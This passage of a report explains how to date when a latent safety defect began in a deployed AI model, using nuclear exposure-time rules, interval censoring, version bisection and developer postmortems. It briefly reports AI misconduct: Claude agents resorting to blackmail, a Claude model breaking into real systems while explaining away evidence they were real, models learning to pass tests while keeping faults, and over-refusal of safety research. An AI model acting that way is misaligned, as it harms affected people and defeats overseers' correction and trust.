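# How far back to date a latent safety defect in a deployed AI model

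## Latent defects, model versions and why the start date matters

A latent defect is a fault that exists in a system before anyone has noticed it. In an AI model, it might be a tendency to give dangerous advice when a question is worded in a rare way, or a safety filter that lets through one class of harmful requests. A developer who finds such a defect months after release has to choose a start date, the date from which to treat the defect as present. The exposure window runs from the start date until the developer has shown that a repair works, and much of what the developer does next depends on its length.

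Engineers had to date latent defects long before chatbots existed. A backup pump that nobody has run since spring may have been broken since then, and a car maker that finds a bad weld has to work out which cars left the factory with it. Much of the method for choosing a start date therefore comes from nuclear safety, product recalls and statistics, and whether it applies to AI models has to be judged case by case.

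### Faults, failures and incidents

Suppose an electrician installs a smoke alarm in March and leaves the wire to the siren loose. Nothing burns in April or May. In June a pan smoulders overnight and the alarm stays silent. The tenant wakes with a headache and blames the cooking. In September an inspector opens the casing and finds the loose wire. The alarm had been defective for six months, although the defect had no effect until June.

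The standard vocabulary for latent defects comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it, as smoke does with a loose wire in a smoke alarm, and most internal faults alternate between dormant and active. In this scheme, "defect", "flaw" and "bug" are words for kinds of fault.

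The usage of "error" and "fault" varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, in which the error (possibly a human mistake) comes first and the fault is its manifestation in the software, nearly the reverse order. The difference matters little for dating a defect, because under either scheme a fault can sit in a system for some time before it produces a failure.

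Avižienis and colleagues call an error "latent" if nobody has detected it, and a fault "dormant" if it is not currently producing errors. In the rest of this report, a latent defect may be dormant or active. An active one may have been producing bad answers for months without anyone tracing them to a common cause.

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts semantically incorrect text as a failure and lists flawed algorithms, model design and poor data among the root causes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common system for reporting AI problems, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not that policy is written down. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A flaw can exist without having caused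 an incident, and a safety defect is a flaw in roughly this sense.

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter more for a learned model than for an alarm. An inspector can point to a faulty wire, but a developer usually has to infer the fault from a pattern of bad outputs. How broadly the developer describes that pattern affects the date. "The model gives unsafe medical advice" is probably true of every version the company has released, while "The model leaves out this warning when the question has this form" may be true of only one. The developer therefore has to settle on a description of the defect before dating it.

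### What a deployed model consists of

The core of a language model is its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that the weights typically stay fixed once a model is in use. A developer improves a model mostly by training it further and releasing the result as a new version.

Users always reach a model's weights through a serving system, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation), safety filters, tools, memory, the routing of requests to servers, and the hardware. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its documentation page *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model identifier do not change, while the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each next word)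 can. If a customer sees a stable model behave differently, Anthropic gives an infrastructure update as the most likely cause.

A defect can therefore begin on a day when nobody touched the weights. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company traced complaints about its coding product to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change to the product | In effect | Models affected |
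|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

These defects affected quality rather than safety, but their dates are unusually complete. A single date for when Claude got worse would have been wrong for nearly everyone, and customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) had none of the three problems.

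Latent defects are even harder to date in agents that store memories, skills or workflow rules. Chen and colleagues describe how unsafe influence can enter this stored material and remain latent across sessions. Such a defect may start on a different day for each user, depending on when the agent stored the harmful item, even if all users have the same model weights.

Most version changes don't show in a product's name. OpenAI offers programmers a model called chat-latest, which is whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the model behind that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a program that called chat-latest from July to the end of November used four versions. Many models also have snapshots, dated copies that a customer can lock in, but in June 2026 OpenAI's *chat-latest* page listed none except chat-latest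 itself. Anthropic's names can also mislead. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated copy, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is one fixed version.

Reports from outside are similarly imprecise. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access channel and location to repair a flaw. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. A complaint such as "Claude did this in May" may be true without identifying the version.

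### When it began, when it did harm, when the developer knew

For the smoke alarm, these dates are March, June and September. People often confuse them with AI models, partly because the public sees only the date of the developer's announcement. The discovery date is when the developer first had evidence of the defect. It matters for judging whether the developer acted fast enough and for legal reporting deadlines, but it does not show how long the defect had existed.

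Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) documents another quality defect. On 5 August 2025 a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and the fix reached the last of the outside cloud platforms on 18 September. A developer who dated the bug only by the spike in complaints would have chosen 29 August, more than three weeks late.

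The discovery date in this case is debatable because it depends on how much evidence of the defect one requires. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when they became more frequent. Counting the early complaints as sufficient evidence would move the discovery date some weeks earlier but would not change the start date.

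A fault can also exist for much longer before it causes a failure. In December 2024 Anthropic put in a workaround for a problem on one type of chip. The workaround happened to hide a different bug, which sometimes caused the operation that finds the most probable next words to return completely wrong results. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing they had solved the underlying problem, and the hidden bug, by then at least eight months old, began to corrupt answers. August 2025 is the more useful date for deciding which old answers to check, but an engineer looking for other uses of the faulty operation needs the earlier date.

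All these bugs came from recorded changes that engineers had made on a particular day. Defects that arise in training are harder to date. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, a growing habit in the company's models of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but it said the habit "may have started earlier". It found the cause only months later, after GPT-5.4. While training models for a "Nerdy" personality, it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it picked up the habit too. On the definition above, the discovery date is November 2025, because discovery requires only evidence that a defect exists, not an explanation of it. The start date remains vague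 even in the company's own account, and a harmful defect could have the same history.

### What depends on the start date

The start date determines which released versions the developer re-tests, which helps establish the version range (the first and last versions that contain the defect). It also determines how far back a look-back review goes (a search of old logs, outputs or versions for earlier signs of the defect) and who should be told about the problem. Liability depends on the start date too, because a defect that first appeared in July could not have caused harm in May.

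Customers need the start date to know which of their own work to redo. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its changelog that it had fixed a bug affecting how well GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations and retry affected workflows. The entry gives no start date for the bug. This hardly mattered because OpenAI had released both models only three days earlier, so customers could redo everything since the release. If the models had been out for nine months, each customer would have had to guess how far back to go.

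The estimate of harm depends on the date too. In the simplest case,

expected number of bad conversations = conversations per day × share affected × days in the window,

so a window twice as long doubles the estimate. The formula assumes a steady rate, and the routing bug shows how far off that can be, since the share of affected requests there rose twentyfold between the first days and the worst hour.

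A window that is too long wastes effort on versions that never had the defect. It also sends warnings to people whose answers were fine, and they may then pay less attention to the next warning. Checking old outputs can reduce users' privacy, because staff may have to read old conversations. Anthropic restricts such access, and reported that the restriction made its 2025 bugs harder to investigate. A window that is too long can also lead engineers to look for the cause in the wrong place. If they believe that a defect goes back to January, they will look in January's training run and may overlook a change made in June.

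If the defect is dated too late, people who received dangerous answers before that date never learn that they did, and the estimate of harm is too low. An older version with the same defect may stay in service for customers who have locked it in. The developer may also respond by going back to the previous version, which doesn't fix the problem if that version already had the defect.

Looking too far back is easier to notice than not looking far enough. A developer that looks too far back finds little in the early months and has some reason to shorten the window, but if the window is too short, nobody checks the months outside it. This is a reason to start with a longer window, at least where checking takes little effort. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it could not reproduce the chip-related bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the suspect code from that model anyway. Withdrawing code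 is a small burden compared with warning several million people, though, so a developer might reasonably re-test from an earlier date than the one from which it notifies users.

### An invented example

The methods for choosing a start date are easiest to compare on one set of facts. Suppose a developer runs a chat service whose model states an unsafe dose of a common medicine when prompts are worded in certain ways.

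| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The developer releases version A |
| 1 April | Version B replaces A |
| 1 July | Version C replaces B |
| 1 August | The monthly safety test, a set of 200 prompts, passes |
| 30 September | The developer finds the defect in C |
| 10 October | The developer verifies that the repair works |

The service handles one million conversations a day, and the defect appears in 1 of every 100,000, so about ten people a day receive an unsafe answer. The developer will not look for those people if it wrongly leaves that day out of the window. The last passed test is the most recent test or real use in which the system worked and which could have revealed the defect. Suppose the developer also skipped the September run of the test, so that the last passed test was on 1 August. It is doubtful that 200 prompts could have revealed a defect this rare.

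The defect was discovered on 30 September, and the window closes on 10 October, but its start date is not settled. The developer could start the window at the passed test in August (the t rule) or halfway between that test and the discovery (the t/2 rule). It could also re-test versions A and B and start the window at the release of the first version that shows the defect, or search its logs and start at the earliest recorded unsafe dose.

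## Dating from the last passed test, or halfway from it

Nuclear power stations have pumps and diesel generators that normally stand idle but have to start at once in an emergency. Operators test them by running them briefly at regular intervals. When a generator fails a test, nobody knows how long it had been broken. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still need a figure, because they estimate how much the fault added to the risk of an accident, and the longer the generator was broken, the greater the added risk.

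The NRC's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) gives rules for choosing how far back to date a fault. Its first stated aim is to make different analysts' results more consistent, and it draws on more than 900 accident precursors going back to 1969. The NRC wrote it for pumps, valves and generators, so applying it to an AI model is an analogy.

### How the NRC counts the days

The handbook's "exposure time", which corresponds to the exposure window of an AI defect, is a period t plus, usually, the repair time. The period t runs from the part's last successful operation to the operation that failed, or to the date someone discovered the fault. Successful operation in real use counts as well as a scheduled test, so if the generator last started properly during a power cut in May, t begins in May.

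If workers alter the part before anyone notices the fault, t ends when that work begins. Similarly, a developer might replace a defective version of a model on 15 September for unrelated reasons and find the defect in old logs in November. Under the NRC's definition, t for that version would end on 15 September.

Repair time runs from when the failure is identified until the part is back in service, which for the NRC includes passing a test after the repair. Analysts generally leave out time when the fault could do no harm, such as when the reactor was shut down and did not need the part. Under the handbook, they may also use their judgment to leave out a long repair if the operator immediately took other precautions, such as posting a fire watch while builders replaced a fire wall. An AI developer that switched off all answers about medicines on the day it found a dosing defect could similarly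 argue for closing the window that day.

### The whole interval or half of it

Under the t rule, the analyst counts all of t and adds the repair time. This is the best estimate when the part failed during or just after its last successful run, because the fault is then about as old as that run. For example, a technician may have made a mistake while shutting the pump down after a test, or a replacement part may have been defective even though it passed its first test.

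The NRC also prescribes the whole interval when nobody knows how the part failed and the investigation was insufficient or is still incomplete. In that case, the whole interval is a cautious default, since the part could have been in a failed state for much less time.

An earlier edition, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2017), gives another example that is closer to a software defect. A pump starts but delivers too little pressure because debris has clogged it. The debris had been in the tank for over a year and was already there when the pump passed its last test. The analyst counts from that test, reasoning that the debris has probably been in or near the suction line ever since.

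The t/2 rule (half the interval, plus repair time) applies when the part could have failed at any point since it last ran. The NRC allows this shorter window only if experts have thoroughly investigated the cause. They must either have ruled out the last operation as the moment of failure or reasonably understand the mechanism, without being able to say when the failure began. Typical mechanisms are corrosion, oxidation and general wear.

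### Run time, continuous running and the one-year cap

For parts that wear only while they run, the handbook counts hours of use instead of calendar days. It dates the failure from when the part could no longer run for 24 hours, the time it must normally last in an emergency under the NRC's risk models.

In the handbook's example, operators test a component by running it for four hours a month from January. It fails on 30 September, after 36 hours of running. The analyst counts back 24 hours of running from the failure, which covers six monthly tests, so the exposure time is six months. Although the fault is known to have begun on 1 January, the first three months are excluded because the component still had at least 24 hours of running left, enough to do its job. If each test had lasted one hour, the component would have run for only nine hours before the failure, and the exposure time would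 be the full nine months.

A model's weights don't wear out with use. An agent that adds to its stored memory in every session might be closer to something that does, because the risk could build up with the number of sessions. A developer would then have to count sessions for each user, and a daily user would have a different start date from a monthly one.

For a latent defect in a model, the NRC's rules for standby equipment are a better comparison than its rule for parts that run all the time, such as a water pump in normal service. That rule sets the exposure time at 24 hours, or the part's required running time if that is shorter. A chat service also runs all the time, and users notice within minutes if the whole service goes down. But a model's ability to give a correct dose in response to an unusual question is more like a standby generator. It matters only when someone asks, and a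 fault in it can go unnoticed while everything else works.

The handbook also usually caps the exposure time at one year, even for a design fault present since installation. The NRC's risk calculation uses a one-year baseline, so the cap is a convention of that calculation, not an estimate of the fault's age. The 2025 edition adds that if the condition lasted longer, analysts should record that as a qualitative factor, particularly when a regulatory decision depends on the analysis. An AI developer would have no good reason to copy the cap when deciding whom to warn. If a defect had been present for 14 months, the people who received unsafe answers in the first two months would go unwarned under the cap.

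### Which rule fits a model defect

The 2025 edition contains a restriction on t/2 that was not in the 2017 edition. The rule is for a "hard failure", meaning that the part did fail when called on or would have failed if anyone had called on it. It is not for a latent condition that might only raise the probability of failure, such as a crack that makes a pump less likely to start. (This is a narrower use of "latent" than in "latent defect", which covers both.)

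The invented chat model gives an unsafe dose in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Described that way, the defect is a small rise in the probability of failure, so t/2 cannot be used. The developer could instead describe the defect as a failure on questions with one particular wording. It would then look like a hard failure if the model got the dose wrong every time. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question may produce an unsafe dose on three attempts out of ten. In that case the defect is still a raised probability of failure, even under the narrower description.

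The NRC makes this restriction because the estimate of a part's failure probability already accounts for uncertainty about how the part degrades. When a pump has certainly failed, the analyst sets that probability to 1, and only the date of failure remains uncertain. If a pump has only become less reliable, the analyst raises the probability by an estimated amount, and halving the time as well would discount the same uncertainty twice.

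This reason applies only partly here. The developer may have measured the figure of 1 in 100,000 by counting unsafe answers in a large sample of recent conversations. The figure would then describe how the model behaves now, with no allowance for doubt about when the behaviour began. Halving the interval would not count that doubt twice, so the developer could reasonably argue for t/2 despite the restriction.

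The other conditions on t/2 are harder to meet, because the mechanism must work gradually and experts must reasonably understand it. A serving system could have such a mechanism. If the model looks up doses with a search tool whose index slowly fills with unreliable pages, the developer may understand the cause without being able to name the day the answers became unsafe. A defect in the weights usually has no gradual mechanism like corrosion. A model that arrived with the defect and passed its early tests is more like the defective replacement part, for which the NRC prescribes t. If the developer doesn't know the cause at all, the answer is again t. So the whole interval is the better default for a model defect, and a developer who prefers half should have to show what changed gradually.

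The handbook gives separate advice on a failure that nobody can reproduce. If a part fails once in a test, works on every later attempt and shows no discernible cause, the analyst assumes a recoverable failure over a suitable period, such as one test cycle. The analyst may also search past event reports for similar failures, which could reveal a chronic problem. The invented service has a monthly test cycle, so one unsafe answer that engineers could not reproduce would justify a window of about a month and a search of the logs for similar answers.

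### Where the half comes from

Halving the interval follows from a short calculation. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand on the reliability of safety systems, gives the general method for finding how long a system has been in a failed state when a test reveals a hidden fault.

Suppose the system works at the last passed test, and that from then on a fault arises at a constant rate λ per day. The probability that it has arisen within s days is 1 − e^(−λs). To find the average number of failed days in an interval of length t, one adds up, over all the days, the probability that the system has already failed:

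∫₀ᵗ (1 − e^(−λs)) ds = t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

This average includes all the intervals in which no fault arises and the number of failed days is zero. The developer already knows that there is a fault, so those intervals don't apply. Dividing by the probability of a fault within the interval, 1 − e^(−λt), removes them:

average time already failed at discovery = t/(1 − e^(−λt)) − 1/λ ≈ t/2 + λt²/12.

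When faults are rare, a fault found by a test has been present for only slightly more than half the test interval on average. One component in the slides fails at a rate of two per million hours and is tested once a year. If a test finds that it has failed, the failure happened half a year plus about 13 hours earlier on average. When faults are frequent, the average rises further above half the interval, because the first fault tends to come early. With a rate of one fault per 60 days and a test every 60 days, it is about 35 days instead of 30.

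This result assumes that the system worked at the last passed test, meaning that the test would have revealed the fault if it had been there. (For tests that miss some faults, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give a formula with a second interval for the missed ones.) Once a fault arises, it must also persist until it is discovered. The rate λ must be constant over the interval and small enough for the second term to be negligible. The date of discovery must not depend on the fault, as when a test falls due on the first of the month.

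A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for a part that can break on any day, but a doubtful one for software, where changes tend to introduce the faults. If a developer changed the system prompt once in the interval, on 10 September, and that change caused the defect, then the defect began that day, and neither t nor t/2 is much use for dating it.

The halfway estimate also assumes a single component. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system that needs two of its three components to work. It fails only when a second component fails, which tends to happen later in the interval, so the average time already failed is t/3. The same fraction applies to two safeguards when harm requires both to fail. For example, an unsafe dose might reach the user of an AI service only if the model produces it and a separate filter lets it through. If both worked at the last passed test and each fails independently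 at a low constant rate, users will have been exposed for a third of the interval on average, or 20 days out of 60. With three such safeguards, the fraction is a quarter. These fractions date the start of the harm, which is later than the first safeguard's failure.

Industrial safety engineers use the same arithmetic outside the nuclear industry. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that when only a test can reveal a dangerous fault, this international standard for safety systems counts the downtime as half the test interval plus the mean repair time. If the system detects the fault itself, the standard counts only the time needed to restore service.

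But the standard uses the formula to predict averages. The operator of a chemical plant with hundreds of valves wants to know what share of the time a valve will be out of order, and errors in individual cases cancel out. A developer dating a single defect has no other cases to offset the error, so half the interval may be the best estimate of the average and still be wrong by weeks.

### When the midpoint misleads

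Statisticians call a date interval-censored when they know an event happened between two observations but not exactly when. This is common in medicine. For example, if a patient tests negative for HIV in January and positive in December, the infection happened at some time in between, and researchers have often assumed it happened at the midpoint.

Skar, Albert and Leitner (2013), in *Towards Estimation of HIV-1 Date of Infection*, checked this assumption using antibody levels. Certain antibodies appear in the blood about three weeks after infection and then rise for roughly two years, so a single measurement gives an idea of when the rise began. The researchers fitted a curve to 2,975 measurements from 718 patients in research cohorts that tested their members at regular intervals, then applied it to 819 patients in Sweden identified through ordinary public-health testing. Of the Swedish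 patients, 350 had a usable measurement and an earlier negative test. For 94% of these, the estimated date fell between the negative and positive tests, after allowing for the margin of error.

In the research cohorts the midpoint was right on average. In the Swedish group the true date lay much closer to the positive test.

A likely explanation is that the cohorts tested people on a fixed schedule, whereas people outside them often get tested because of a symptom or a risky encounter. The infection then influences the test date, which violates the last assumption in the derivation of t/2.

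Many discoveries of AI defects resemble the Swedish cases. If a developer finds a defect in a scheduled test, the date of discovery doesn't depend on the defect, so the midpoint may be reasonable. If the developer finds it because users complain, the defect helped prompt its own discovery, and a defect that produces many complaints is unlikely to have gone unnoticed for long.

We can estimate the size of this effect for the invented service, which gives ten unsafe answers a day. Suppose the defect was equally likely to start on any day between 1 August and 30 September. If each unsafe answer has a 1 in 500 chance of leading the developer to the defect, the defect's average age at discovery is about 24 days, compared with 30 at the midpoint. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average falls to about 10 days, which puts the start around 20 September. When users can't tell that an answer is wrong,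 as is likely with a plausible dose, few will complain, and the estimate moves back towards the midpoint.

The choice of date can also change a study's conclusion. *Temporal trends in, and risk factors for, HIV seroconversion* used routine records from Zimbabwe's national programme for sex workers. Midpoint dates and randomly chosen dates gave similar results. But when the researchers dated each infection to one month before the positive test, the infection rate no longer appeared to fall over time.

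Vandormael, Cuadros and colleagues (2020), in *HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population*, warn that dating infections to the midpoint between tests can severely bias yearly infection rates when the tests are a year or more apart. Half of the gaps in their data were longer than three years. They drew many possible dates from each person's interval rather than choosing one, giving more weight to dates that were more likely given facts such as the person's age. They repeated the analysis on 300 sets of dates so that the results reflected the uncertainty about the dates.

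A developer could do the same with possible start dates, giving more weight to days on which engineers changed the serving system. Without such information, the developer can still calculate a range. If every start date between 1 August and 30 September is equally likely, the invented service gave about 400 unsafe answers by the end of the repair, with a 90% range of roughly 130 to 670. This range is more informative than 400 alone and does not assume that the defect began at the midpoint.

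### Both rules on the invented example

In the invented example, t is 60 days, from 1 August to 30 September, and the repair took another ten days. The t rule gives a window of 70 days, and the t/2 rule gives 40. If the developer had run the skipped test on 1 September and the model had passed, t would have been 29 days.

| Last passed test and rule | Start date | Window | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
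| 1 August, t | 1 August | 70 days | 700 |
| 1 August, t/2 | 31 August | 40 days | 400 |
| 1 September, t | 1 September | 39 days | 390 |
| 1 September, t/2 | mid-September | 24.5 days | 245 |

The first two rows differ by 300 people. Whether the developer should look for them depends on why it wants the date. For estimating total harm, 400 is sensible if the assumptions behind t/2 hold, because the cases in which it is too high balance those in which it is too low. These errors don't balance in a look-back review. If the defect was equally likely to start on any day of the interval, there is an even chance that it started before 31 August. In those cases it started 15 days earlier on average, so a review that begins on 31 August would miss about 150 people who received an unsafe answer.

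A developer can therefore use both rules, searching the logs from 1 August and basing its estimate of harm on the midpoint, 31 August, as long as it says which date it used for which purpose. Otherwise, a regulator who saw only the estimate might think the developer had found evidence that the defect began on 31 August.

Both rules rely on the model having been free of the defect on 1 August, but a test of only 200 prompts could easily miss a defect this rare.

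### The case for dating from tests

The method's main advantage is that it is repeatable. Two analysts who use the same rule will arrive at the same window if they have the dates of the last passed test, the discovery and the verified repair. They don't need access to the weights or a theory of how the model works. This matters for AI because the cause of a defect may take months to establish, or may never become clear, and users need a warning in the meantime. The t rule gives an answer on the day of discovery, and the developer can revise it later.

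Test dates are also hard to manipulate. A developer that chooses a start date after finding a defect already has some idea of how many people each choice would oblige it to contact. Under the t rule, the start date comes from a record made before anyone knew of the defect. The NRC's conditions on t/2 make manipulation harder still, since an operator that investigates poorly must use the longer window. If a company could use the shorter window without an investigation, it would have a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

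This protection depends on a strict definition of a pass. When a standby pump starts in an emergency, there is little doubt that it worked. But a chat service completes a million conversations a day, nearly all harmless, and a developer could call any of them a success. The last success would then always be a few seconds old, and t would be close to zero. Only a success that could have revealed the defect should count. It would be safer to decide before release which tests qualify, and to have someone outside the company keep the results.

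The rule also gives developers a reason to test often. If nobody skips a run, t cannot exceed about 31 days with a monthly test or seven days with a weekly one. In the example, a pass on the skipped September test would have made the window 31 days shorter under the t rule and removed 310 people from the search. A failure would have revealed the defect 29 days earlier and spared about 290 people an unsafe answer. However, passing a poor test shortens the window as much as passing a good one, so a developer could keep its windows short by running an easy test every day.

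Laboratories face a similar choice with measuring instruments. Suppose a scale passes calibration in January and is found in July to read 2% high. Any weighing since January may be wrong, so a careful laboratory would treat them all as suspect. It would not start from April, the midpoint, because a customer whose sample it weighed in February needs to know that the result for that particular sample may be wrong.

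If the laboratory has kept old samples, it can go beyond the rule by reweighing them on a sound scale, working back from June, to find out when the readings began to drift. A developer that has kept its old versions and configurations can similarly run the failing prompts on each of them.

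## Dating from the version that introduced the defect

A developer that can still run its old versions has stronger evidence of when a defect began than the date of a test. Suppose a model gives an unsafe dose in September and nobody has changed its weights since its release in July. It would have given the same answer in July. On this view, a defect that comes from training is a design fault, like a badly placed fuel tank. Every copy has it from the first day, and the start date is the day the developer released the first version that contains it.

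The last passed test then no longer helps date the defect. If a version's weights never changed, a defect present in them on 30 September was also present on 1 August, so a test the version passed on 1 August missed it. The t/2 rule does not apply either, because the fault did not arise at an unknown moment between two tests. This reasoning holds only for defects in the weights, since a change elsewhere in the serving system can make an unchanged model misbehave. The NRC similarly treats a design fault in a pump as present since installation, subject to its one-year cap.

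A defect may also be older than the version in which somebody notices it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists several ways training can go wrong. In one, a model picks up a behaviour in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, and later training fails to suppress it. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models acting as agents have resorted to blackmail. Successive versions often share much of their training, so a developer that finds such a defect in its newest version should suspect the older ones as well.

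### Version ranges and bisection in software

Programmers have dated defects by version for decades. When somebody finds a security hole in a widely used program, the public record usually gives a range, from the release that introduced the flaw to the last one before the fix. Heartbleed, for example, was a hole in the encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. A programmer introduced it in a change at the end of 2011, which went out with release 1.0.1 in March 2012. The flaw affected releases 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f, but not the older 1.0.0. The maintainers fixed it in release 1.0.1g in April 2014, so the exposure window was more than two years.

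Some databases of flaws in open-source software also allow a zero in place of the introducing version, which marks every release before the fix as affected. Zero is the cautious entry when nobody has traced the flaw's origin.

Programmers trace a defect to the change that introduced it by bisection. They start with an early version known to be good, a later one known to be bad, and a test that tells them apart. Then they test the version halfway between. If it is bad, the defect came in earlier and they search the first half. Otherwise they search the second. Each test halves the number of changes that could have introduced the defect, so ten tests are enough for about a thousand changes. The search ends with a single change to read, often a few lines long.

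This works if the test gives the right answer every time and if the flaw, once introduced, stays in every later version up to the known bad one. Both conditions can fail for language models.

### Re-testing the old versions of a model

For a model, the procedure begins with a test that reproduces the defect, made up of a set of prompts and a rule for judging the answers. When Anthropic notices a misbehaviour in use or in an audit, it already builds a simple fixed evaluation that recreates the problem, and then tries out repairs against it. Engineers could run the same evaluation on older versions. The results would be more trustworthy than on newer ones, because a version older than the test had no chance to learn to pass it while keeping the underlying fault. Anthropic trains its repairs on separate data to reduce that risk in newer versions.

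The developer then tests each retained version with the serving system used at the time. Suppose version A ran behind a filter that caught unsafe doses, and the developer dropped the filter when it released B. Without the filter, A would fail the test although no user of A ever saw an unsafe dose. Testing old weights behind a better filter from this year would lead to the opposite mistake, passing a version that did give users unsafe doses.

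One clean answer proves little, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If a version gives the unsafe answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

so the developer needs about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing the defect at least once. In the invented service, the defect appears in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, which means 300,000 trials for each version. But if engineers have found a wording that draws out the unsafe dose three times in ten, ten trials will do. Most of the effort should therefore go into finding out what sets the defect off.

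Engineers will have found that wording by working on version C, and an older version may have the same defect at a lower rate or respond to a slightly different wording. If A gives the unsafe dose on one attempt in twenty, ten trials will all give safe answers 60% of the time. If n trials turn up no unsafe dose, that shows only that the rate is probably below 3/n. The developer should therefore try many wordings on the old versions, and run far more trials than it took to expose the defect in C.

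Missing the defect in a test is especially damaging in a bisection, because the engineer labels a bad version good, drops everything before it from the search and dates the defect too late. With three versions, there is no reason to take that risk, since testing them all takes little longer. Bisection becomes worthwhile with dozens of candidates, such as the intermediate copies of a model that developers save during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing several of these snapshots before release, and the same snapshots could help engineers find when in training a defect appeared.

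Once the developer has identified the first bad version, it compares that version's training with that of the last good one. This is harder than comparing a few lines of code, because the two versions may differ in their data, rewards and methods. Developers can still sometimes find the cause. Anthropic noticed that its models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, and traced the problem to an imbalance between existing training datasets. It showed that certain stylistic features of prompts were causing the refusals, and corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research. In other cases there may be no single faulty item to find, since Anthropic warns that bad behaviour can come from many examples that each look harmless.

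### What a developer has to keep

A developer can re-test an old version only if it has kept the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic undertook to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model used heavily inside the company from that date, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research comparing past models with present ones, users' attachment to particular models and the possible welfare of the models. The document does not mention dating defects, but keeping the weights makes re-testing possible. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but the model should still be available to test if someone finds a defect in its successors.

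The commitment covers the weights and a report on each retired model, which includes an interview with it. It does not cover system prompts, filters or training records. A developer could use the weights to establish that a retired model's weights had a defect and to find the first version that had it. It would need the prompts and filters to establish what users had seen, and the training records to identify the change that introduced the defect.

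A customer or regulator also cannot re-test a retired model unless the developer runs it for them. Anthropic says it withdraws old models because the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in line with their number, but it describes storing the weights as a small, low-cost step. A developer could therefore store every version and bring one back only when it needed to date a defect.

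### Behaviours that fade and return

Bisection can fail even with perfect records, because a model's behaviour does not always switch once from good to bad. When Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude 4 models during training, some did better on biological and chemical tasks and others on hacking or autonomous work. The company recorded the highest score that any snapshot achieved, rather than assuming that the last would be the most capable. If a defect also comes and goes between snapshots, a bisection may land on a good snapshot between two bad ones and miss the defect in the earlier one.

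Other defects are present in every version to some degree. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. It found no definite root cause, and the behaviour had generally become less common over time. On a simulated task that recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Looking for the first bad version would be the wrong approach here, because the rate varied from version to version without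 any clear beginning.

For a defect of this kind, the developer has to choose the failure rate at which it will call a version defective. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would pass that task with a threshold of 50% but not with one of 10%. The developer should publish the threshold with the range, and preferably choose it before seeing the results.

Versions also don't follow one another in a single line. A developer may release a fast model and a slower reasoning model from the same generation, and train the next generation partly on text the previous one generated. A defect can then return in a later model after the developer has removed it from the product, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

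### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI first noticed the goblin habit while looking into a different complaint. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit did not seem alarming at the time.

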